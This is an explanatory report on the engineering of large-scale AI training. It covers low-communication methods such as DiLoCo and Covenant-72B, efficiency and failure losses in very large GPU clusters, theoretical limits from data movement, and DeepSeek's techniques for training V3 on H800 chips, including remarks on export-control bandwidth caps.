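Some developers train models on computers that exchange data only over the internet. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed, which is about 60,000 times slower than an H100's NVLink in one direction. It calculates that, with ordinary data parallelism at that speed, each update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 8 days, and the full run of 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

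Better overlap cannot close a gap that large. The chips have to communicate less often, and the best-known way to do this is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps on its own data. It then compares its parameters with those it started from. The groups average these differences and use them to update a shared model, from which they all begin the next round:

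Average change = (1/M) × sum over the M groups of (old parameters − new parameters)

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how DiLoCo treats the average change in the groups' models as if it were a gradient and applies a second optimiser with momentum, so that part of each update carries over into the next. In the original experiments, this worked much better than simply averaging the models' parameters.

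Communicating once every H steps reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but the data for each exchange is still sent all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep computing. In the 2026 experiments, Google used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was sent at every step. Each fragment had two steps to arrive.

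The groups can also send shorter numbers. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues shortened each number in the changes from 16 bits to 4, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.09 per cent. The error rose by 32 per cent with 2 bits and by 83 per cent with 1 bit.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, reports that these methods reduced the bandwidth required from 198 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to 0.84 Gb/s in simulations of training across eight data centres. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

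### What the largest runs achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own distant clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. Google's experiments are of the first kind. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines another example, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

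Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 over the internet on up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) presented a 72-billion-parameter model and described its training as the largest run of this kind so far. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
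|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 30 | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, according to Lidin and colleagues (Epoch AI gives 7 minutes). Covenant-72B computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, even though its model was seven times as large.

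Most of the difference comes from compression. Covenant-72B's participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, each as a 2-bit value plus 12 bits for its position. That is 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. Each participant recorded what it left out and added most of it to the next round. This may be why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's test.

The reported communication time is hard to reconcile with the reported link speeds. The 32-bit changes for 72 billion parameters take up 288 GB, so each participant had to upload about 2 GB per round after compression. Lidin and colleagues assume limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, the upload takes more than two minutes, and downloading the other 19 participants' data takes about ten. The reported 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes instead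 of megabits. If they are in megabits, the chips would have spent only about 60 to 65 per cent of their time computing.

The finished model did about as well as older models of its size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models used different data and training methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and a developer using the data and methods of 2026 should be able to train a better model with the same amount of computing.

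### The loss in quality

The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so each operation may contribute less to the finished model. The share of time spent computing does not measure this loss. Epoch AI concludes from experiments published in 2025 that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It estimates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much arithmetic as a centralised run, based on what it calls a naive extrapolation of this trend.

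Google's more recent results look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared DiLoCo across eight groups with ordinary data parallelism on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and found similar scores at every size. They also report that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models train for longer. After 26 billion tokens, their 2-billion-parameter DiLoCo model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for ordinary training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it averaged 64.9, compared with 64.5.

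These averages are too coarse to rule out a loss of the size Epoch AI describes. In ordinary training of the same model, ten times as many tokens raised the text average by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much compute would add only about 1.2 points, and less in longer runs, where extra data helps less. Similar runs in the paper often differ by around half a point or more. Google's results make a large loss at eight groups unlikely, but they provide little evidence about hundreds of groups.

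### How far training over the internet can scale

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will not be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP with fairly basic methods. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression could allow a model 8 times as large, trained with about 64 times as much compute, and that hiding more of the communication could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these gains would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tested many of these methods at scale or in combination.

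Assembling enough chips is harder. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue.

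Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as a comparison. At its peak, that network could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An AI network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 in the coming years, but is unlikely to match the size of the largest centralised runs this decade.

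A company that fills a data centre with H800s does not face this problem. It owns its chips and can connect the nodes at 50 GB/s per chip, 800 times the download speed assumed for Covenant-72B. DiLoCo also does little about the H800's slower links, which are inside the node. It reduces traffic between groups of chips, but the chips within each group usually still exchange data at full speed. In Covenant-72B, for example, each group was one node of eight B200s that shared a copy of the model. The choice of how to split the work among chips matters more for the links inside a node.

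Low-communication training is a greater threat to the 1 GB/s cap that BIS suggested in 2023 for groups of up to 256 accelerators. Google's run across four regions used links of 2 to 5 Gb/s (about 0.25 to 0.6 GB/s), already below that cap. With Covenant-72B's compression, a group training a 100-billion-parameter model would send less than 3 GB every 30 steps. At 1 GB/s, that would take about three seconds, plus the time to receive the other groups' data, instead of more than three minutes in every step.

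In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss similar limits on groups of chips and still regard fast links as essential for training the most capable models with current techniques. If decentralised training improves enough, they expect it to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing or location checks.

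## What does training lose when the work is spread over more chips?

Each chip in a larger cluster does less useful work, even if it keeps its full link speed, because it spends more of each step waiting and failures interrupt it more often. Some of these losses depend only on the number of chips, while others shrink if each chip is slower, so they do not all affect a buyer of many weak chips equally.

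### Idle time in the pipeline

Chips in a pipeline sit idle at the start and end of each step. With p stages, m micro-batches and a simple schedule, the idle time as a share of the whole step is:

Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Adding chips raises the share of time they sit idle if the batch stays the same size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s, in 16 stages of 8 chips. A cluster of 8,192 chips held 64 copies, and each copy received 32 sequences per step. Doubling the cluster to 16,384 chips doubled the number of copies to 128, which left each with 16 sequences. If every sequence is one micro-batch, the idle share rises from 32 to 48 per cent.

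Better schedules avoid most of this. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) proposed an interleaved schedule, in which each group of chips holds several separate slices of the model instead of one block of consecutive layers. Each micro-batch then goes through the pipeline v times, and the idle share falls to (p − 1) ÷ (vm + p − 1). They report that this raised throughput by at least 10 per cent. Meta used such a schedule for Llama 3. If v were 8, the idle share would rise from 5.5 per cent on the smaller cluster to 10.5 per cent on the larger one. Meta measured a drop in throughput of about that size, from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s per chip, and attributes it to the smaller batch per copy of the model.

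*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that removes the idle time. It needs about twice the memory and at least 2p − 1 micro-batches, where p is the number of stages. With 16 stages, each copy of the model needs at least 31 micro-batches. Each copy of Llama 3 had that many on 8,192 chips but not on 16,384.

None of these formulas includes chip speed. About 109,000 H20s have the same peak computing speed as 16,384 H100s. At 128 chips per copy, the H20s would hold 853 copies of the model, each processing two or three sequences. Even with v at 8, the chips would be idle about 44 per cent of the time. A buyer would have to divide the work differently, for example by using fewer stages or splitting each sequence among several chips.

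### Why a larger batch helps only up to a point

The other way to keep every copy busy is to enlarge the batch. The chips use a batch to estimate how to adjust the model's parameters, and once that estimate is accurate, extra examples barely improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

Progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + c ÷ b)

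Here b is the batch size and c is the critical batch size, at which a step makes half the greatest possible progress. So the number of steps is proportional to 1 + c/b, and the total arithmetic to 1 + b/c. The table gives both as multiples of their lowest possible values.

| Batch size | Steps needed | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Twice critical | 1.5 | 3 |
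| 6.7 times critical | 1.15 | 7.7 |

Suppose a developer trains at the critical batch size on H100s, switches to 6.7 times as many H20s, and enlarges the batch to give each chip as much work per step as before. Training then takes 43 per cent fewer steps but nearly four times as much computation.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in training. Meta began training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens and ended with 16 million. Researchers disagree about how fast the critical size grows from one generation of models to the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 100 times the compute could use batches about twice as large. DeepSeek researchers found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches almost five times as large.

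If the batch can't grow, adding chips leaves less work for each. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Llama model on a fixed batch of 32 examples, using the best way to divide the work at each cluster size. Going from 2 nodes of H100s to 32 cut MFU from 40 per cent to less than 15, so sixteen times as many chips trained the model at most six times as fast. A batch of 32 is tiny, though, and with Llama 3's much larger batch, doubling the cluster from 8,192 chips gave about 1.86 times the speed.

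Slower chips can hide communication behind a smaller piece of work, because they take longer to process it. An H20 given 15 per cent of an H100's tokens takes about as long to process them as the H100 takes to process the full amount. If both chips have the same links, data parallelism hides its communication equally well in both clusters.

### Delays that do not shrink

Every message between chips takes some time to arrive, however little data it contains. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this latency at about 1 microsecond for a single InfiniBand transfer. It was up to tens of microseconds across Meta's Llama 3 cluster. A ring of N chips needs N − 1 rounds to collect a complete set of parameters, and each round has its own delay:

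Total delay = (N − 1) × latency per round

In sharded data parallelism, where chips fetch each layer's parameters shortly before using them, a ring may have to go through all these rounds for every layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, a chip that processes 8,192 tokens at 400 TFLOP/s takes about 9 milliseconds for the forward pass through one layer. At 5 microseconds per round, the delay is 0.6 milliseconds with 128 chips and 10 milliseconds with 2,048, so computation can hide it only in the smaller cluster.

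Fernandez and colleagues measured this effect with a model of that size. They first used sharded data parallelism alone and kept the number of examples per chip constant, so the batch grew with the cluster. Between 128 and 2,048 H100s, throughput per chip fell by 37 per cent, while power draw per chip fell only from 658 to 620 watts. Adding tensor parallelism on the 2,048 chips shortened the rings and raised throughput by 53 per cent, which recovered nearly all of the loss.

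### How often a large cluster fails

In ordinary training, one failed chip stops the whole job, because each step needs results from all the chips. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours for hardware failures, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance.

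One interruption every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips is one per 50,700 chip-hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, then:

Time between interruptions = chip-hours per interruption ÷ number of chips

At the same reliability per chip, a cluster of 109,000 H20s would be interrupted every 28 minutes on average. This estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because software bugs caused 13 per cent of Meta's interruptions and would not necessarily become more frequent with more chips. GPU problems caused 59 per cent, or one interruption per 86,000 chip-hours. This agrees with *FFTrainer* (2025), which gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures for most commodity GPUs.

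But reliability differs a lot between clusters. The next table adds a figure for Meta's smaller jobs, cited in *TrainMover* (2024), and two figures for larger clusters from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Meta engineers.

| Meta's training jobs | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
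| 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |
| 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

A cluster of 109,000 H20s would fail every 46 minutes at the per-chip rate of the 32,000-GPU job, and every 16 or 17 minutes at that of the 100,000-GPU cluster. Meta had aggressively isolated malfunctioning chips on the 32,000-GPU job, which helps to explain its lower failure rate. Meta's largest cluster spanned several buildings and may have had more network equipment that could fail, but that is a guess. A buyer can't assume that reliability per chip stays constant as a cluster grows.

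Some faults are harder to find than a dead chip. On the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and individual investigations took several hours to several days. A working but slow chip can also hold up thousands of others.

### What checkpoints and spare servers recover

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, they replace the faulty server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. With a restart time of R and an interval of s between checkpoints, a failure costs about:

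Lost time per failure = R + s ÷ 2

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of a current checkpoint interval. At that interval, each failure would destroy about 15 minutes of work on average. A cluster that fails every three hours can tolerate that loss, but one that fails every 28 minutes cannot. ByteDance's system instead saves a checkpoint at every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent.

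The remaining loss is the time it takes to restart training after a failure. At Meta, finding a replacement server could take up to five minutes if the whole job first returned its chips to the company's cloud. Meta and ByteDance now keep a few spare servers ready. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, these spares made recovery up to 10.9 times as fast. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance's system spent up to 97 per cent of the time on productive training.

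Spare servers are not enough for the largest clusters, because restarting also takes longer there. Salpekar and colleagues report that connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's own communication software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes that software, reports that the software made start-up as much as 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs. The complete restart still took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, went into training.

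The 32,000-GPU job had spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training, equivalent to about 31,000 GPUs that never stop. A 100,000-GPU job that spends 44 per cent of its time training is equivalent to 44,000. Tripling the number of chips therefore increased productive chip-hours by less than half.

Meta's remedy is to restart only part of the cluster. It divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue without it. To rejoin, the group loads the latest checkpoint directly from GPUs in other groups and contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange, after which it is in the same state as the others. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent productively from 44 to 80 per cent. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant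 effect on the quality of the finished model, but they extrapolated this from tests on 256 GPUs.

In a cluster of 109,000 H20s with a failure every 28 minutes, a 10-minute pause after each failure would waste 36 per cent of the time, and a 3-minute pause would waste 11 per cent. The 11 per cent is close to the loss of just under 10 per cent that Meta reported for Llama 3. A buyer could therefore keep this loss small, but only with recovery software of a kind that Meta did not describe until 2026.

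### Efficiency measured at scale

In the best published runs, large clusters have kept MFU between about 40 and 55 per cent. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues reached 52 per cent of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model. *MegaScale* (2024), from ByteDance and Peking University, reports 55.2 per cent for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. That was 1.34 times the result with Megatron-LM, the software from the 2021 paper, which implies that Megatron-LM reached about 41 per cent. At this scale, switching to ByteDance's software increased training speed about as much as adding a third more chips would. Llama 3 reached 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s and 41 per cent on 16,384. It reached 38 per cent when Meta trained it on much longer texts.

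The newest reports on very large clusters give more detail on lost time than on MFU. Besides shortening the pauses after failures, Meta's communication software made each training step of its Llama 4 models up to 12 per cent faster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does give an MFU for training on Nvidia's B300, which was 21 per cent when training ran steadily and 18 per cent including the slow period after each restart.

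The percentage is low partly because the B300 has a high peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Twenty-one per cent of that is about 470 TFLOP/s, only slightly more than an H100 delivered when training Llama 3. The two models have different designs, so this is not a fair test of the chips, but it suggests that faster chips are harder to use fully.

Fernandez and colleagues compared chips more directly by training the same model on A100s and on H100s, with the best division of the work for each. They measured an MFU of 59.7 per cent on the A100s and 40.8 per cent on the H100s. The H100's peak computing speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but its memory and NVLink are only about one and a half times as fast. One H100 did as much useful work as 2.2 A100s. Comparing peak speeds can therefore exaggerate how many slower chips a buyer needs, at least when their memory and links are less far behind than their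 computing speed.

### The limits on data movement

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run could become before data movement seriously reduced its efficiency. Epoch AI bases its threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on their work. In their simulation of H100 clusters, MFU at that threshold falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

The limit exists because a larger run needs more chips, while the batch size and the width of the model grow more slowly. Each chip receives smaller pieces of the matrices. Arithmetic on a piece shrinks faster than the data the chip has to move for it, so eventually the links and memory cannot keep up. When bandwidth is the constraint, combining their equations gives:

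Largest efficient run ∝ (link speed)⁴ × (memory speed)² ÷ (computing speed)⁴

Halving the link speed lowers the limit 16-fold, and halving the computing speed raises it 16-fold. The equations treat each node as a single device, so "link speed" means the speed of the network between nodes. They leave out the H800's slower NVLink, although it could matter in a more detailed model. An H20 with the same network and memory speed as an H100 would have a limit about 2,000 times as high. Latency would then limit training at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

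Latency sets an absolute limit on the size of a training run, even if the operator accepts very low efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a minimum of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its associated communication. Each layer needs four of these in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit at most about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

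This calculation does not include chip speed, so weaker chips do not change the limit by themselves. They could lower it if the larger cluster had higher latency, since doubling the latency cuts the limit to a quarter. In Meta's 100,000-GPU network, latency between buildings was 30 times as high as within a rack. Developers can keep the most latency-sensitive communication inside one building, as Meta does.

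These limits are very uncertain. Both rise with the square of the batch size, and if batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's researchers found, the simulated limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 3 × 10³³. The calculations also leave out failures. At Llama 3's MFU of 41 per cent, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need more than 6 million H100s or about 42 million H20s. With one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours, the H100 cluster would fail about every 30 seconds and the H20 cluster about every 4 seconds.

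## How did DeepSeek train V3 on 2,048 H800s?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 language model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has reduced NVLink speed, so DeepSeek had to keep slow links from holding up the computation. Its engineers had some practice at this because they had chosen slow links for an earlier cluster to save money.

### An earlier cluster with cheap links

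Fire-Flyer 2 dates from 2021, before the US chip controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in the PCIe version, which plugs into the expansion slots of an ordinary server. Every eight chips shared one 200-gigabit InfiniBand card, which gave each chip about 3 GB/s, and at first the chips had no NVLink. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX-A100, has nine such cards and connects all eight of its chips by NVLink.

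| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Cluster of DGX-A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, per chip | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Cost of servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Cost of network (same units) | 350 | 4,000 |

An and colleagues sum this up as about 80 per cent of the performance at half the cost, with 40 per cent less energy. The cost figure follows from the table, although about two-thirds of the saving comes from cheaper servers and the rest from the network. The performance figure is weaker evidence about the links between chips, because it is based on matrix multiplication, which each chip does by itself. It mainly reflects the lower speed of the PCIe version of the A100.

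In their scaling tests, going from 64 chips to 512 cut the time per training step of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from 64.1 seconds to 9.7. Eight times the chips gave 6.6 times the speed, or 82 per cent of the ideal. The paper reports 91 per cent, which doesn't match its own step times. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached 93 per cent of the ideal when scaled from 40 chips to 320, but only 76 per cent at 640.

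Much of this depended on software. Nvidia's standard library for averaging gradients reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s between these servers. DeepSeek's replacement, HFReduce, copies the gradients from a server's eight GPUs into main memory, where the CPU adds them up, and sends only the sum over the network. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s and left the GPUs free to keep computing. For pipeline parallelism, DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the eight GPUs in a server used their shared network card at different times.

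The design eventually proved inadequate for large language models, so DeepSeek added NVLink bridges, which connect the chips in pairs, to make tensor parallelism practical. The bridges were unreliable, and NVLink errors made up 43 per cent of the GPU errors that the cluster logged in a year. For mixture-of-experts models, An and colleagues planned a new kind of server with one network card per chip.

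### The V3 cluster

The V3 cluster's network follows that plan. The cluster has 256 nodes, each with eight H800s and eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards, so each chip has 16 times as much network bandwidth as in Fire-Flyer 2. Within a node, NVLink connects the chips at 200 GB/s in each direction, though software can use only about 160 GB/s. InfiniBand provides 50 GB/s per chip, or about 40 GB/s in practice when messages are small.

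In DeepSeek's H800 servers, NVLink is about four times as fast as the network between nodes. In an H100 server with the same network cards, it would be nine times as fast. Zhao and colleagues say the eight network cards compensate for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 servers also have one card per chip. DeepSeek's network between nodes was therefore about the same as an H100 buyer's, while its connections within each node were much slower.

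The network has eight separate planes. The first chip in every node connects to the first plane, the second chip to the second plane, and so on. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect up to 16,384 chips this way, while a conventional network of that size would need a third layer. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for three layers. They trained V3 on both this network and a conventional one at practically the same speed.

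DeepSeek used only an eighth of that capacity. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints" but don't name any. They may mean the 2023 US rule that put the H800 under export controls.

### Dividing the model without tensor parallelism

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers sends every token to one shared expert and to eight of 256 others.

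DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, or about four layers and 128 chips per stage. Within a stage, it spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight nodes, so each chip held four experts. For the rest of the model, it used data parallelism and divided the working data of the optimiser (the program that updates the parameters) among the chips.

DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism in training V3, because the H800's NVLink made it inefficient. The formula for dense models gives a rough estimate of the inefficiency, since V3 uses about 600 million parameters per layer for each token, close to what the formula assumes for a model of its width, 7,168. If eight chips shared each layer and each computed at 400 TFLOP/s, communication would take 43 per cent as long as computation on H800s and 19 per cent as long on H100s. If communication and computation did not overlap, each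 step would take about 20 per cent longer on H800s than on H100s.

Because DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism, each chip had to store and process whole matrices instead of slices, which took more memory. To make room, DeepSeek had the chips discard some intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them when needed. It also stored many activations in 8 bits and part of the optimiser's data in 16 bits instead of 32. These savings required some extra arithmetic but almost no extra communication.

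### One token's route to its experts

The bottleneck for expert parallelism is instead InfiniBand. A token's experts can be on any of eight nodes, so much of the traffic has to cross it.

Suppose a token is on the third chip of node 1. For each layer, a small routing network scores all 256 experts by how well they suit the token. Each node holds 32 experts. The software adds the two highest scores in each node, keeps the four nodes with the highest sums, and chooses the eight highest-scoring experts from those nodes. These might be in nodes 2, 4, 5 and 7, two in each.

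The chosen experts in node 2 are on the first and sixth chips. The token's chip sends one copy of its 7,168 activations over InfiniBand to the third chip of node 2, which forwards it over NVLink to the first and sixth. Nodes 4, 5 and 7 receive and forward their copies in the same way. The InfiniBand sender and receiver always have the same position in their nodes, so the traffic never switches network planes.

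The results return by the same route. The third chip of node 2 adds up the outputs of both experts and sends back the sum, so only one result per node crosses InfiniBand. Each activation takes 1 byte on the way out and 2 bytes on the way back, where DeepSeek wanted more precision. The table compares this method with sending a separate copy to every expert.

| Per token, in one layer | One copy per expert | One copy per node |
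|---|---|---|
| Copies sent over InfiniBand | 8 | 4 |
| Data sent out | 57 KB | 29 KB |
| Data sent back | 115 KB | 57 KB |
| Time at 50 GB/s | 3.4 microseconds | 1.7 microseconds |

NVLink still has to carry all eight copies, but at 160 GB/s this takes only about 1.1 microseconds and happens while InfiniBand carries other tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that NVLink could deliver a token to 3.2 experts per node in the time InfiniBand takes to send one copy, so V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. The H800's NVLink is fast enough for this traffic, and an H100's faster NVLink would have helped little.

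The four-node limit may reduce quality somewhat, because a token can't always go to its eight highest-scoring experts. Zhao and colleagues report that they first tested how the routing affected accuracy on small models, but they give no figure.

Training can also slow down if the software sends too many tokens to the same expert, because that expert's chip falls behind and the others have to wait. DeepSeek gives each expert an adjustable bonus that the software uses only when choosing experts. After each step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

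With at most four copies per layer, a token needs about 10 MB of InfiniBand traffic for the forward and backward passes together. Sending this at 50 GB/s takes about 0.2 milliseconds, roughly a third as long as the computation takes at 400 TFLOP/s. With nine copies per layer, communication would take almost three-quarters as long as computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a less favourable ratio of computation to communication, about 1:1, but doesn't specify whether this is before or after the savings from the routing limit. The calculation above also leaves out latency and uneven traffic.

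### Doing two passes at once

At a 1:1 ratio of computation to communication, chips that alternated between the two would compute only half the time. DeepSeek developed a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to give the chips other work during transfers.

DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can compute on one while the other's tokens are in transit. To make this overlap possible, it divides each pass through a layer into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' computation and collecting the results. It also splits the backward computation into the gradients of the layer's inputs and the gradients of its parameters. The preceding layers need the input gradients to continue the backward pass, but the parameter gradients are less urgent and can be computed during gaps in the schedule.

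For this to work, each chip needs a forward and a backward pass to run at the same time, so DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. The chips at each end hold the model's first layers as well as its last. The pipeline therefore has to store two copies of the parameters, but spreading the experts over 64 chips keeps each chip's share small.

DualPipe also shortens the idle time at the start and end of a step. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these formulas for p pipeline stages:

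Idle time, simple schedule = (p − 1) × (F + B)

Idle time, DualPipe = (p ÷ 2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

Suppose that a full backward pass through a stage takes twice as long as a forward pass, that half of the backward pass is spent on the parameters' gradients, and that overlapping a forward and a backward pass takes as long as running them one after the other. With 16 stages, a chip then idles for the time of 45 forward passes under the simple schedule, 15 under an earlier schedule that, like DualPipe, postpones the parameters' gradients, and 14 under DualPipe. DualPipe's main advantage over the earlier schedule is therefore that it overlaps communication with computation.

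Zhao and colleagues timed the parts of a V3 training step:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping forward and backward passes | 13.95 | 70% |
| Forward or backward work without a partner | 3.60 | 18% |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 2.06 | 10% |
| Updating the parameters | 0.29 | 1% |

DeepSeek still assigned 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, to communication. These 20 move data between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up experts' results and convert numbers from one format to another, which leaves their Tensor Cores largely idle. If the other units were always busy with arithmetic, this would reduce each chip's computing speed by 15 per cent, equivalent to losing about 310 of the 2,048 chips.

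Software caused part of this loss. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* presents a newer library that uses eight multiprocessors to reach the full bandwidth of the NVLink connections in Nvidia's own H100-generation servers. Between nodes, it uses about four to come close to the network cards' full speed.

### Arithmetic in 8 bits

DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that in theory doubles computing speed compared with 16 bits. FP8 also halves the data that chips send to the experts and reduces memory use, which helped DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism. The H100 can do the same arithmetic, so FP8 gets more out of either chip. It doesn't fix slow links, which limit performance more when chips compute faster.

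Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can force the software to round all the others coarsely. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups of 128 activations or 128 × 128 blocks of parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group. It keeps higher precision for the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the routing of tokens to experts.

The H800's Tensor Cores also lose precision when they add up the products, because they keep only about 14 bits. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software moves the running total to other circuits after every 128 products and continues the addition there in 32 bits.

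To measure the effect on quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in each format. After roughly a trillion tokens, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) differed between formats by less than 0.25 per cent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this as within the normal randomness of training.

### Checking the reported results

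| Stage of training | H800 hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that renting the chips to train V3 would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Pre-training on 2,048 H800s works out to 54 days.

At 6 operations per active parameter for each token, pre-training took:

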